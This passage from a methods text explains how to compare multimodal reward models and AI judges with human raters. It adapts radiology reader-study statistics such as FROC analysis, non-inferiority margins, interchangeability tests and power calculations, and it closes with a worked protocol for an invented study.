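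Saturation narrows the gaps between scores but doesn't reverse their order, so the investigator can check how often the response with both errors scores below the one with only the added error. If the native error (a wrong count) lowers the score in 85% of images without the added error and 84% with it, the model is still detecting the native error, however small the gap. A fall to 60% would suggest that the model often misses it. This check works less well if the model rounds its scores, because responses near the bottom will tie. Small effects of wording can also reverse the order when the gap is narrow.

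Two further controls help with these cases. One replaces the swimming pool with a flaw unrelated to the image, such as rude language, using examples that lower the score by the same amount. If the gap for the mirrors shrinks just as much, the low score is the likely cause. The other control makes the native error unmistakable, for example by claiming there are forty mirrors. If the gap shrinks for four mirrors but not for forty, saturation is a poor explanation.

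The swap test, which checks whether a judge uses the image, is useful here too. If swapping in a photo with four mirrors doesn't reverse the gap, the experiment can't measure missed visual errors.

Human scores may saturate as well. In Zouhar and colleagues' experiment, translations already scored about four points lower when raters saw the model's marks, which may partly explain why the garbled phrase lowered the score less. If raters mark individual errors as well as giving an overall score, researchers can distinguish an error the raters missed from one that hardly changed the score.

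### Marking and rating each error

An ordinary ROC analysis can give a reader credit for saying a caption contains an error even if the reader has misidentified the error. In *free-response* analysis, which radiologists use when an image may contain several abnormalities, readers mark each suspected abnormality and rate their confidence in it. The investigator then decides which marks match true abnormalities and counts the rest as false marks.

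On an X-ray, a mark usually counts as a match if it falls close enough to the abnormality. Text needs a different rule because readers may mark different amounts of text for the same error. If the caption "Four bicycles lean against the wall" gives the wrong number, one reader may mark "Four" and another the whole sentence. Requiring a close match would wrongly reject the longer mark, but accepting any overlap would let a reader get credit for every error by marking the entire caption. FLAWS matches passages by edit distance, a measure of how many words differ, or by using a language model to check whether they correspond.

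Overlap alone can be a poor measure of whether a mark is correct. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), model marks that a manual check found correct overlapped with human marks by only 24% on a strict measure and 51% on a lenient one, partly because some human marks were poor. *First Come First Served* counted a bug as found only if the reviewer's comment was near it and clearly described it. Caption readers could similarly add a few words to each mark, such as "only three bicycles". Someone who doesn't know the experimental condition could then decide whether the explanation matches the error, counting each error only once.

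The *FROC curve* (free-response ROC curve) plots the share of true errors found against the average number of false marks per case as the confidence threshold falls. Suppose a reader checks three captions, and the first has three errors while the other two are correct. In the first caption, the reader marks the wrong color of an awning with a confidence of 90 and the wrong number of bicycles with 60, but misses a misquoted sign. The reader also marks two correct details as errors, one in the first caption with a confidence of 40 and one in the second with 50. The third caption gets no marks.

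| Marks counted | Errors found | False marks per caption |
|---|---|---|
| 90 or above | 1 of 3 | 0 |
| 60 or above | 2 of 3 | 0 |
| 50 or above | 2 of 3 | 0.33 |
| 40 or above | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |

An ordinary ROC curve ends at the top right corner, but this one ends where the reader stops marking, and the number of false marks has no fixed upper limit. This makes the area under the curve hard to compare between readers. A common alternative summary score, or *figure of merit*, is the chance that a true error gets a higher rating than the highest-rated false mark on an error-free case. Anything unmarked gets the lowest possible rating, and a tie counts as half.

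Comparing each of the three errors with each of the two correct captions gives six comparisons. The awning (90) and the bicycles (60) are both rated higher than the false mark in the second caption (50) and the third caption, which has no marks, for four wins. The unmarked sign is rated lower than the false mark and ties with the third caption. A tie counts as half a win, so the figure of merit is 4.5/6, or 0.75. This version ignores the false mark in the caption with errors, though other versions include such marks.

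In the added-error test, the investigator would remove any marks on the swimming pool and calculate the figure of merit for the native error with and without the pool present. A reader who becomes more reluctant to mark anything will leave more native errors unmarked, and the resulting ties can lower the figure of merit even if the reader can separate right from wrong as well as before. The later ratings of every sentence avoid this problem because they don't depend on whether the reader made a mark.

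### Using span-level benchmarks

Several recent benchmarks record where the errors in a description are. DetailVerifyBench covers 1,000 images with captions averaging over 200 words, and *Hallucination Localization in Video Captioning* (2025) provides 1,167 video captions with marked errors. These could supply the cases for a free-response study, but the benchmarks' usual metrics measure something slightly different.

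DetailVerifyBench's main scores count words. If one error is eight words long and another is a single wrong number, a judge that finds only the longer one has marked 89% of the wrong words but 50% of the errors. A free-response analysis counts each error once, but it also needs confidence ratings, and the models in DetailVerifyBench only tag suspected errors. *HalLoc* (2025) trains a detector that gives an error probability for each word or word piece. An investigator could group neighboring suspicious words into one mark, assign it their highest probability, and draw a FROC curve.

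The results will depend on the quality of the human marks. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowd workers passed the attention checks, and experts who reviewed a small sample of marks found that slightly over half were on text with no error. Annotators also overlook errors, as Riley and colleagues' translators did on their first pass. On DetailVerifyBench's real errors, at most 16% of the words each model marked matched the annotators' marks. Most of the unmatched words are probably false alarms, but some may be errors that the annotators missed, so someone should check a sample of them against the images before using the labels to score judges.

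## Comparing a reward model with a human panel

A developer who calls a reward model "as good as human raters" could mean that it is as accurate as the average rater, as accurate as a panel's majority vote, or able to replace one rater without a noticeable difference. A model can meet one of these standards and fail another, so the investigator has to choose the claim before choosing the test.

Suppose three raters are each right on 80% of preference pairs and make independent errors. Their majority vote is right about 90% of the time, so a model that is right 85% of the time is better than the average rater but worse than the panel. Whether the model could replace a rater unnoticed can't be determined from accuracy alone, because it depends on how often the model agrees with the other raters. For example, if the raters all make the same mistake, a model that gets the pair right will stand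 out.

### One model against a sample of raters

Radiologists faced this comparison when software began to find tumors without a doctor's help. The software is a single fixed reader, and the radiologists are a sample from a larger population. *Chapter 10 Standalone CAD*, from Chakraborty's online book on reader studies, suggests that developers seldom measured such software on its own partly because they had no accepted method for doing it. (CAD stands for computer-aided detection.)

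Chakraborty's solution is to subtract the software's accuracy from each radiologist's accuracy on the same cases and analyze the differences. If the average difference is zero, the software is as accurate as the average radiologist. With *r* raters, the variance of the average difference is:

(1/r) [σ²_R + V + (r − 1)C]

σ²_R is the variance of the raters' true accuracies. V is the variance that the choice of cases adds to one rater's difference from the model, and C is the covariance between two raters' differences. σ²_R stays in the formula because no rater is on the model's side of the comparison. C is also large, because the model's own luck with the sampled cases affects every difference.

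In a hypothetical study, 12 raters and a reward model judge the same 300 pairs. Each is right about 80% of the time, the standard deviation of the raters' true accuracies is 4 percentage points, and the results of any two judges on a pair, whether human or model, have a correlation of 0.3. The standard error of the difference between the model's accuracy and the raters' average accuracy is then 2.3 percentage points. With unlimited raters it would still be 1.9 points, because the model would have judged only 300 pairs.

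*Chapter 38 Standalone CAD vs. Radiologists* extends an earlier method that accounted only for variation between readers. In this example, the earlier method would give a standard error of 1.3 points, and the conclusion would apply only to other raters judging the same 300 pairs.

Another group of researchers copied the software's results until there was one copy per radiologist, then ran the usual two-treatment analysis. According to RDocumentation, a site with manuals for the R statistics language, this gives the same p-value as Chakraborty's method, but the intermediate quantities are meaningless. An investigator who copies a reward model's verdicts should therefore not interpret the variance components that the analysis reports.

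### How close is close enough?

A nonsignificant difference is poor evidence that a model matches people, since a small enough study will find no significant difference between almost any two readers. Before collecting data, the investigator should instead set a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest acceptable loss of accuracy. In Hillis and Schartz's version, a new method is non-inferior if the upper end of the 95% interval for the old method's advantage in accuracy is below the margin.

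With a margin of 5 points, a model passes if it trails the raters by 1 point with an interval from −2 to 4. A model with the same estimated accuracy but an interval from −6 to 8 does not pass. It may be just as good, but the study was too small to show it. A model can also pass while being significantly worse than the raters, for example with an interval from 1 to 4, because the developer has decided that a loss of up to 5 points is worth the savings.

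### Could the model replace a rater unnoticed?

Obuchowski's *interchangeability* test needs no reference standard. *How to show that a new imaging method can replace a standard* explains the idea, which is to measure how often readers agree when they all use the current method, then how often they agree when one of them uses the new method. For a reward model, the comparison becomes:

index = agreement between two raters − agreement between a rater and the model

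An index near zero means that replacing a rater would hardly change how often the panel agrees. *MRI of non-specific low back pain and/or lumbar radiculopathy* resamples the patients 1,000 times and recalculates the index each time to find a confidence interval. The investigator then checks whether the interval's upper end is below a margin.

The test also works for measurements. *Equivalence of Anteroposterior and Frog-Leg Lateral Radiographs in Measuring Acetabular Index* compares angles that four doctors measured on two kinds of hip X-ray, using a margin of 3 degrees that the investigators chose by consensus. *Can an artificial intelligence powered software reliably assess pelvic radiographs?* applies an interchangeability index to software and three human readers, which is close to comparing a reward model with a panel.

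Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, developed a similar test for language models. It has five steps:

1. Set aside one rater's labels.
2. For each item, calculate how often the model agrees with the remaining raters, and how often the rater who was set aside agrees with them.
3. Find the share of items on which the model does at least as well as that rater, and the share on which the rater does at least as well as the model. Ties count toward both.
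4. Test whether the rater's share exceeds the model's by less than an allowance, ε, which reflects how much cheaper the model is.
5. Repeat for every rater, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 for expert raters, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. The allowance is larger for experts because their time costs more.

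Two of their ten datasets involve images. In one, six trained raters scored features of skin lesions. Gemini 1.5 Pro beat all six raters and GPT-4o beat none, although the two models' correlations with the human scores were similar, at 0.73 and 0.67. The models did well on color but had trouble with asymmetry and irregular borders. These models are now old, but the difference between features is a reason to test each one separately.

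### One data set, two answers

The following results are invented. Three raters and a reward model each judged which of two image descriptions was more accurate, for 100 pairs. Independent checkers established the correct answers. The raters disagreed on 12 pairs, and each rater disagreed with the other two on four of them.

| Raters | Model | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | Right | 66 |
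| All three right | Wrong | 6 |
| All three wrong | Right | 14 |
| All three wrong | Wrong | 2 |
| Two right, one wrong | Right | 9 |
| Two right, one wrong | Wrong | 3 |

Each rater is right on 80 pairs and the model on 89. The 95% interval for the model's lead runs from about 0 to 18 points, so with a margin of 5 points the model is clearly non-inferior to these three raters.

The reward model fails the interchangeability test. Any two human raters agree on 92 of 100 pairs, but the model agrees with a given rater on only 75. The index, which is the difference between these two rates, is 17 percentage points, with an interval from about 9 to 25.

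The model also fails the alternative annotator test. Whichever rater the investigator sets aside, that rater agrees better with the other two on 20 pairs, the model does on 3, and they tie on 77. The rater therefore does at least as well as the model on 97% of pairs, and the model does at least as well as the rater on 80%. The 17-point gap has a standard error of 4.5 points, so it isn't significantly below even the most generous allowance of 20 points, and the model beats none of the three raters.

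Both agreement tests penalize the model mostly for the 14 pairs on which it was right and all the raters were wrong. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when labels are categories, the best possible model in their test always gives the majority label. Such a model would pass here with a perfect score but be right on only 84 pairs.

If the raters had been stating preferences, there would be no correct answer independent of their ratings. The 14 pairs would then count against the model, and the agreement tests would be the right ones.

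### Panels whose members change

The alternative annotator test requires the same raters to judge all the items, which is rare in crowd work. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its procedure repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each. It measures agreement among the three with Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected statistic similar to Fleiss's kappa, then replaces one label with the model's and measures agreement again. By default, the model passes if the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10%, with 95% confidence.

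In simulations with 200 items, 98% of models more accurate than the simulated raters passed the test, compared with fewer than 5% of less accurate models. Results were similar on CIFAR-10H, an image dataset with known answers. Of the nine model-prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

Omar and colleagues ran the test with 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt that asks for reasoning, and in 95 with the best prompt for each combination. Results varied greatly between tasks. No model passed on Flickr8k, where people rate how well captions fit photographs. Human agreement there is 0.87, so the margin is only 0.013. The best model lowered agreement to 0.85.

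The margin can be too lenient when human agreement is low. In two datasets of preferences between generated outputs, human agreement was 0.12. If coin flips replaced one of three raters, only one of the three pairs of raters would still agree more often than chance, so agreement would fall by about two thirds, to 0.04. That loss of 0.08 is within the margin of 0.088, so a judge that ignored the images could pass. In simulations, random judges began to pass when human agreement was below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when it is at least 0.2. Human agreement may be lower than that for many preferences about images.

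A model that follows the majority can also pass, and usually did in simulations where a larger and a smaller group of raters had different preferences. Omar and colleagues suggest testing the model against each group separately if both matter.

### How many raters and how many cases

*Power* is the chance that a study will detect a difference of a given size. Hillis and Schartz show how to calculate it for a comparison of two treatments. A pilot study supplies the variance components. The investigator then scales the error variance and covariances to the planned number of cases, but leaves the treatment-by-reader variance as it is. If the pilot had *c\** cases, the planned study has *c* cases and *r* readers, and the true difference is *d*, the next step is to calculate:

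λ = (r·d²/2) / {σ²_TR + (c\*/c) [σ²_ε − Cov1 + (r − 1)(Cov2 − Cov3)]}

λ measures how far the F statistic should lie above the values expected by chance. Software converts it into power.

Hillis and Schartz used the MRI study of tears in the aorta as their pilot. To detect an AUC difference of 0.05 with 80% power, the numbers required are:

| Readers | Cases | Total readings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | More than 2,000 | More than 12,000 |
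| 5 | 213 | 2,130 |
| 6 | 170 | 2,040 |
| 7 | 148 | 2,072 |
| 8 | 134 | 2,144 |

The total number of readings hardly changes between five and eight readers, so the choice depends on whether readers or verified cases are harder to get. Three readers would not be enough even with unlimited cases, because σ²_TR does not shrink as *c* grows and power would reach only about 62%.

If the conclusion only has to cover the five readers in the study, they need to read 126 cases instead of 213. Using the smaller number is legitimate if the investigator states the narrower conclusion. A developer might reasonably do this if the same two judge models will continue to do all the judging.

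Power depends heavily on the assumed difference, because *d* is squared. *Chapter 11 Sample size estimation* uses the same pilot data but assumes the observed difference of 0.044. Ten readers then need 163 cases for about 80% power, which is more cases than eight readers needed for a difference of 0.05. Hillis and Schartz advise basing *d* mainly on the smallest difference that would matter in practice, since a pilot's estimate may be too large by chance.

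*Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* describes a typical radiology study as having 4 to 10 readers, with 25 to 100 diseased cases and as many healthy ones. Benchmarks for reward models have far more cases but often only one or two judges, which is probably too few.

### The reliability ceiling of a single judge

In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) measured how a shortage of judges affects text benchmarks. The study collected 350,000 judgments of responses from 42 systems (14 language models with three prompt configurations each). Nine judge models scored each response three times from 0 to 5. The prompts came from the public benchmarks MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, and from a set that Anand had screened for prompts on which systems differ.

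The study applies generalizability theory to differences between systems, not between individual answers. Reliability is therefore the share of the variance in systems' average scores that comes from real differences between systems. With one judge and unlimited prompts, it can't exceed:

ceiling = σ²_system / (σ²_system + σ²_system-by-judge)

The system-by-judge variance comes from judges who favor different systems. It is the same quantity as the treatment-by-reader variance in a reader study, with systems as treatments and judges as readers. In both formulas, this term shrinks as the number of readers grows and does not depend on the number of cases.

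| Prompts | Ceiling, all nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 |
| Screened set | 0.746 | 0.929 |

The nine judges include a deliberately weak model, an outdated one, and a second copy of another judge, accessed through a different provider. Anand treats the six current models as the main panel because nobody would choose the other three today. With these six, every ceiling except MT-Bench's is above 0.8, the conventional standard for good reliability. A published reliability figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the author says which judges it covers.

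Anand recommends adding judges before adding prompts. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 on MT-Bench with 30 prompts takes 25 judges from the wider panel, or five current ones. But 25 are needed largely because 30 prompts are too few. Anand's published variances suggest that about six judges would be enough with 60 prompts, and three with unlimited prompts. More prompts can't raise a single judge's reliability above a fixed limit, but they still help when there are several judges.

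Changing the scoring instructions helped more than adding judges. Anand rescored MT-Bench responses with the benchmark's own instructions, its 1–10 scale, and reference answers for math, reasoning and coding. On matched data, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3. (This 0.798 matches the figure for six current judges only by coincidence.)

### Pairwise comparison and the first-position advantage

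Anand then had four judges compare each of 12 systems with a fixed baseline, GPT-4o mini, on 24 prompts. The judges chose the better response instead of scoring each one, and saw every pair in both orders. The ceiling rose to 0.986 (95% interval 0.934 to 1.000), partly because the systems ranged from very weak to fairly strong. Without the 2023 models, the ceiling was still 0.954 or 0.974, depending on which response came first.

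This is encouraging for reward models, which developers mostly use to compare responses, but the experiment used only text and a few judges. High reliability also doesn't mean the judges are right. When Anand went from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles on a set of article summaries, reliability rose from 0.711 to 0.959, but the rank correlation with three experts rose only from 0.596 to 0.710.

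The pairwise judges also favored whichever response came first. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first than when it came second. This advantage varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25 points.

For comparison, the median improvement in 53 published win-rate comparisons was 7.0 points. Always putting a new system first would inflate its win rate by 4.3 points, half of the 8.6 points, relative to the average over both orders. If two systems each appear first against the same baseline, the part of the first-position advantage that they share cancels out of the difference between their win rates, but the part that varies between systems remains, so investigators still need to balance the order.

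Even with balanced orders, small improvements are hard to confirm. Anand calculates that with one judge and 30 prompts, the smallest detectable difference in win rate is 19.1 points. It falls to about 10 points with the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard or the 805 of AlpacaEval 2, and 37 of the 53 published improvements were smaller than that. Anand treats the judge as a sample from a wider population of judges. A developer who only wants to know what one judge prefers could detect somewhat smaller differences, but the conclusion would not extend to other judges.

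### More cases or more raters per case?

When each judgment costs the same, Anand's variance estimates give the best way to divide a budget. For MT-Bench with 0–5 scores, the best designs are:

| Total judgments per system | Prompts | Judges | Runs per judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 30 | 4 | 1 |
| 360 | 60 | 6 | 1 |
| 1,080 | 108 | 10 | 1 |

Both numbers grow with the budget, and it is never worth spending any of it on repeated runs. The ideal panel would be smaller for pairwise comparisons, because the judges disagreed little about which system was better.

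Human panels probably need more raters than model panels. In Anand's analysis of the article summaries, the ratio of rater-by-system variance to variance from real differences between systems was 0.07 to 0.13 for judge models, 0.34 for experts and 0.67 for crowd workers. The comparison covers one quality of one set of summaries, so the ratios could be very different for answers about images.

Testing whether a model can replace a rater requires at least three human labels per item to measure how much people agree. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, three was the most efficient number of labels to compare at a time, and comparing more added little. About 100 items were usually enough for a good model to pass. Calderon and colleagues similarly found that most models able to pass their test did so with fewer than 100 items when ε was 0.2, and with 100 to 150 when it was 0.1.

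An investigator who measures repeat noise should also check that each repeat is a new judgment. In Anand's first attempt, 99.8% of the repeated judgments were identical because the service was returning saved responses, which would have made the judges seem almost perfectly consistent.

### Dividing raters and cases into blocks

In a fully crossed study, every rater judges every case under every treatment. With 12 raters, 300 cases and 2 treatments, this takes 7,200 readings. In a *split-plot* design, the investigator divides the raters and cases into separate blocks and crosses them only within each block. Dividing the same raters and cases into three blocks of 4 raters and 100 cases reduces the total to 2,400 readings. Twilt and colleagues' prostate study used a split-plot design with six blocks.

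The loss of precision is small. The table uses the variance components from the earlier rubric example, scaled to the number of cases in each design:

| Design | Readings | Standard error of the AUC difference |
|---|---|---|
| 12 raters, all 300 cases | 7,200 | 0.016 |
| Three blocks of 4 raters and 100 cases | 2,400 | 0.018 |
| 4 raters, all 300 cases | 2,400 | 0.022 |
| 12 raters, the same 100 cases | 2,400 | 0.024 |

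Dividing the study into blocks cuts the number of readings by two thirds, to 2,400, but raises the standard error by 17%. The block design is more precise than either smaller crossed study with the same number of readings because it keeps all 12 raters and all 300 cases. It is less precise than the undivided study because each rater judges only 100 cases, which makes each rater's AUC noisier.

Blocks are most useful when raters' time is the main constraint. If verifying the correct answer is expensive, it makes more sense to have every rater judge every verified case. Each block also needs enough right and wrong answers to calculate an AUC, and the analysis must account for the blocks.

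Sometimes a rater can't work under both treatments, for example because training with one rubric would affect how the rater uses the other. Each treatment then needs its own group of raters, which means more raters in total. In Hillis and Schartz's example, it took two groups of ten readers to match the power of eight readers who used both methods, with about the same number of cases.

### A computer model in place of human observers

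Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction*, used a split-plot design to compare a model with people. They studied how much detail remains when a faster MRI scan collects less data and software fills in the rest. They inserted either a short line or a pair of dots into simulated brain images, and an observer identified which of two images contained the dots. People would have needed far too long to judge every condition, so Yu and colleagues trained a neural network to do the task in their place.

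The size of the main study, four readers and 640 pairs of images, was calculated from a pilot with three people and 50 pairs. Each reader judged a different set of 160 pairs, under all four combinations of two reconstruction methods and two scanning speeds. This took 2,560 readings, compared with 10,240 if every reader had judged every pair.

Yu and colleagues decided in advance that the network was similar enough to people if its accuracy was within 10 percentage points of theirs:

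| Method and speed-up | People | Network | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, 4.9 times | 91% | 95% | 4.3 points (−0.8 to 9.5) |
| AI-based, 4.9 times | 95% | 98% | 2.9 points (−0.8 to 6.6) |
| Conventional, 16.4 times | 89% | 95% | 6.5 points (3.4 to 9.5) |
| AI-based, 16.4 times | 96% | 96% | 0.3 points (−1.9 to 2.4) |

All four intervals are within the margin, but in the third row the network is clearly better than people, so "similar" does not mean equal. With a margin of 5 points, only the last row would have passed. Yu and colleagues justified their margin partly by citing a study in which radiologists' AUCs ranged from 0.631 to 0.905. That range shows how much radiologists vary, but not how large a difference would be harmless. When people are wrong 4% of the time, a network could be wrong nearly 14% of the time and still be within a 10-point margin.

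They then used the network to evaluate the reconstruction methods. The AI-based images looked smoother and scored better on standard measures of image quality. But at the lower speed-up, the network's AUC for the shortest signals (4 millimeters) was about 25% lower than with a full scan. The human readers had judged only signals of 5 to 8 millimeters, so the largest loss was at a length where nobody had compared the network with people. Similarly, a developer who validates a reward model on ordinary answers and then uses it on unusually subtle errors can't be sure that it matches human raters on those errors.

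### A protocol for one study

This invented study tests whether a developer can use a multimodal reward model instead of trained raters to check image descriptions.

The claim to be tested is that the reward model picks the more factually accurate of two descriptions of an image at a rate no more than 5 percentage points below the average trained rater's. The developer sets this margin before the study by deciding how many extra errors the savings would justify.

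**Cases.** The investigator draws image prompts at random from real use and collects two responses to each from the systems that the reward model will judge. Two checkers who will not serve as raters compare every statement in the responses with the image, without seeing the reward model's scores, and resolve any disagreements. The investigator excludes pairs with equally accurate responses, since the claim doesn't cover them, and does not use a judge model to filter pairs. Collection continues until there are 900 usable pairs, which the investigator divides at random into three blocks of 300.

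The panel has twelve raters, recruited and trained in the same way as the people the model would replace. Four of them judge each block. The reward model judges all 900 pairs, and its version and settings stay fixed throughout.

**Rating scale.** For each pair, raters choose the more accurate response, with no ties allowed, and give their confidence from 50% to 100%. Kwon and colleagues' ultrasound study likewise collected both a yes-or-no decision and a graded score for every case. Raters then say which response they prefer overall, but only the accuracy choice counts toward the main claim. The reward model's choice is the response with the higher score, and a tie counts as half right.

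Each rater sees the pairs in a different random order. In each block of four raters, two see a given pair with one response first, and the other two see it reversed. Raters judge 30 of their pairs again at least a month later, which shows how consistent they are. The reward model scores each response separately, so order can't affect its scores.

**Analysis.** For each rater, the investigator subtracts the model's accuracy from the rater's accuracy on the 300 pairs that rater judged, then averages the 12 differences. The investigator treats both raters and pairs as random. With the variances assumed earlier, the standard error is about 1.7 points, compared with 2.3 if all 12 raters judged the same 300 pairs. Both designs take 3,600 human readings. If the model and the average rater are equally accurate, the study has about an 80% chance of confirming the claim. The investigator should first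 check the assumed variances in a small pilot.

The investigator also calculates the interchangeability index within each block, separately for accuracy and for overall preference. These secondary results have their own margins, and a good result on one of them doesn't make up for a failure of the main claim.

**Reporting.** Suppose the raters average 81.0% and the model 80.2%, a difference of 0.8 points with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 4.3. The model is then non-inferior. The report should give this interval, the margin, each rater's accuracy, agreement between raters, how often raters chose the first response, and how many pairs the investigator set aside. It should also give the variance components. Hillis and Schartz note that few investigators publish these, although others need them to plan studies.

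*Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve* (Dendumrongsup, Plumb and colleagues, 2014) reviews how radiology studies report their design, statistical models and assumptions. The same reporting categories would also suit comparisons of a reward model with a human panel. Papers that use judge models often leave out such details. In Anand's audit of 227 papers that used judge models to compare systems, 91% named the judge, but only 46% reported any uncertainty and only 16% controlled the order of the responses.

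The conclusion should state which populations it covers. In this study, they are raters recruited and trained as these were, and pairs from this product that differ in factual accuracy. The result applies to one version of the reward model, so the developer would have to repeat the test for an updated version.
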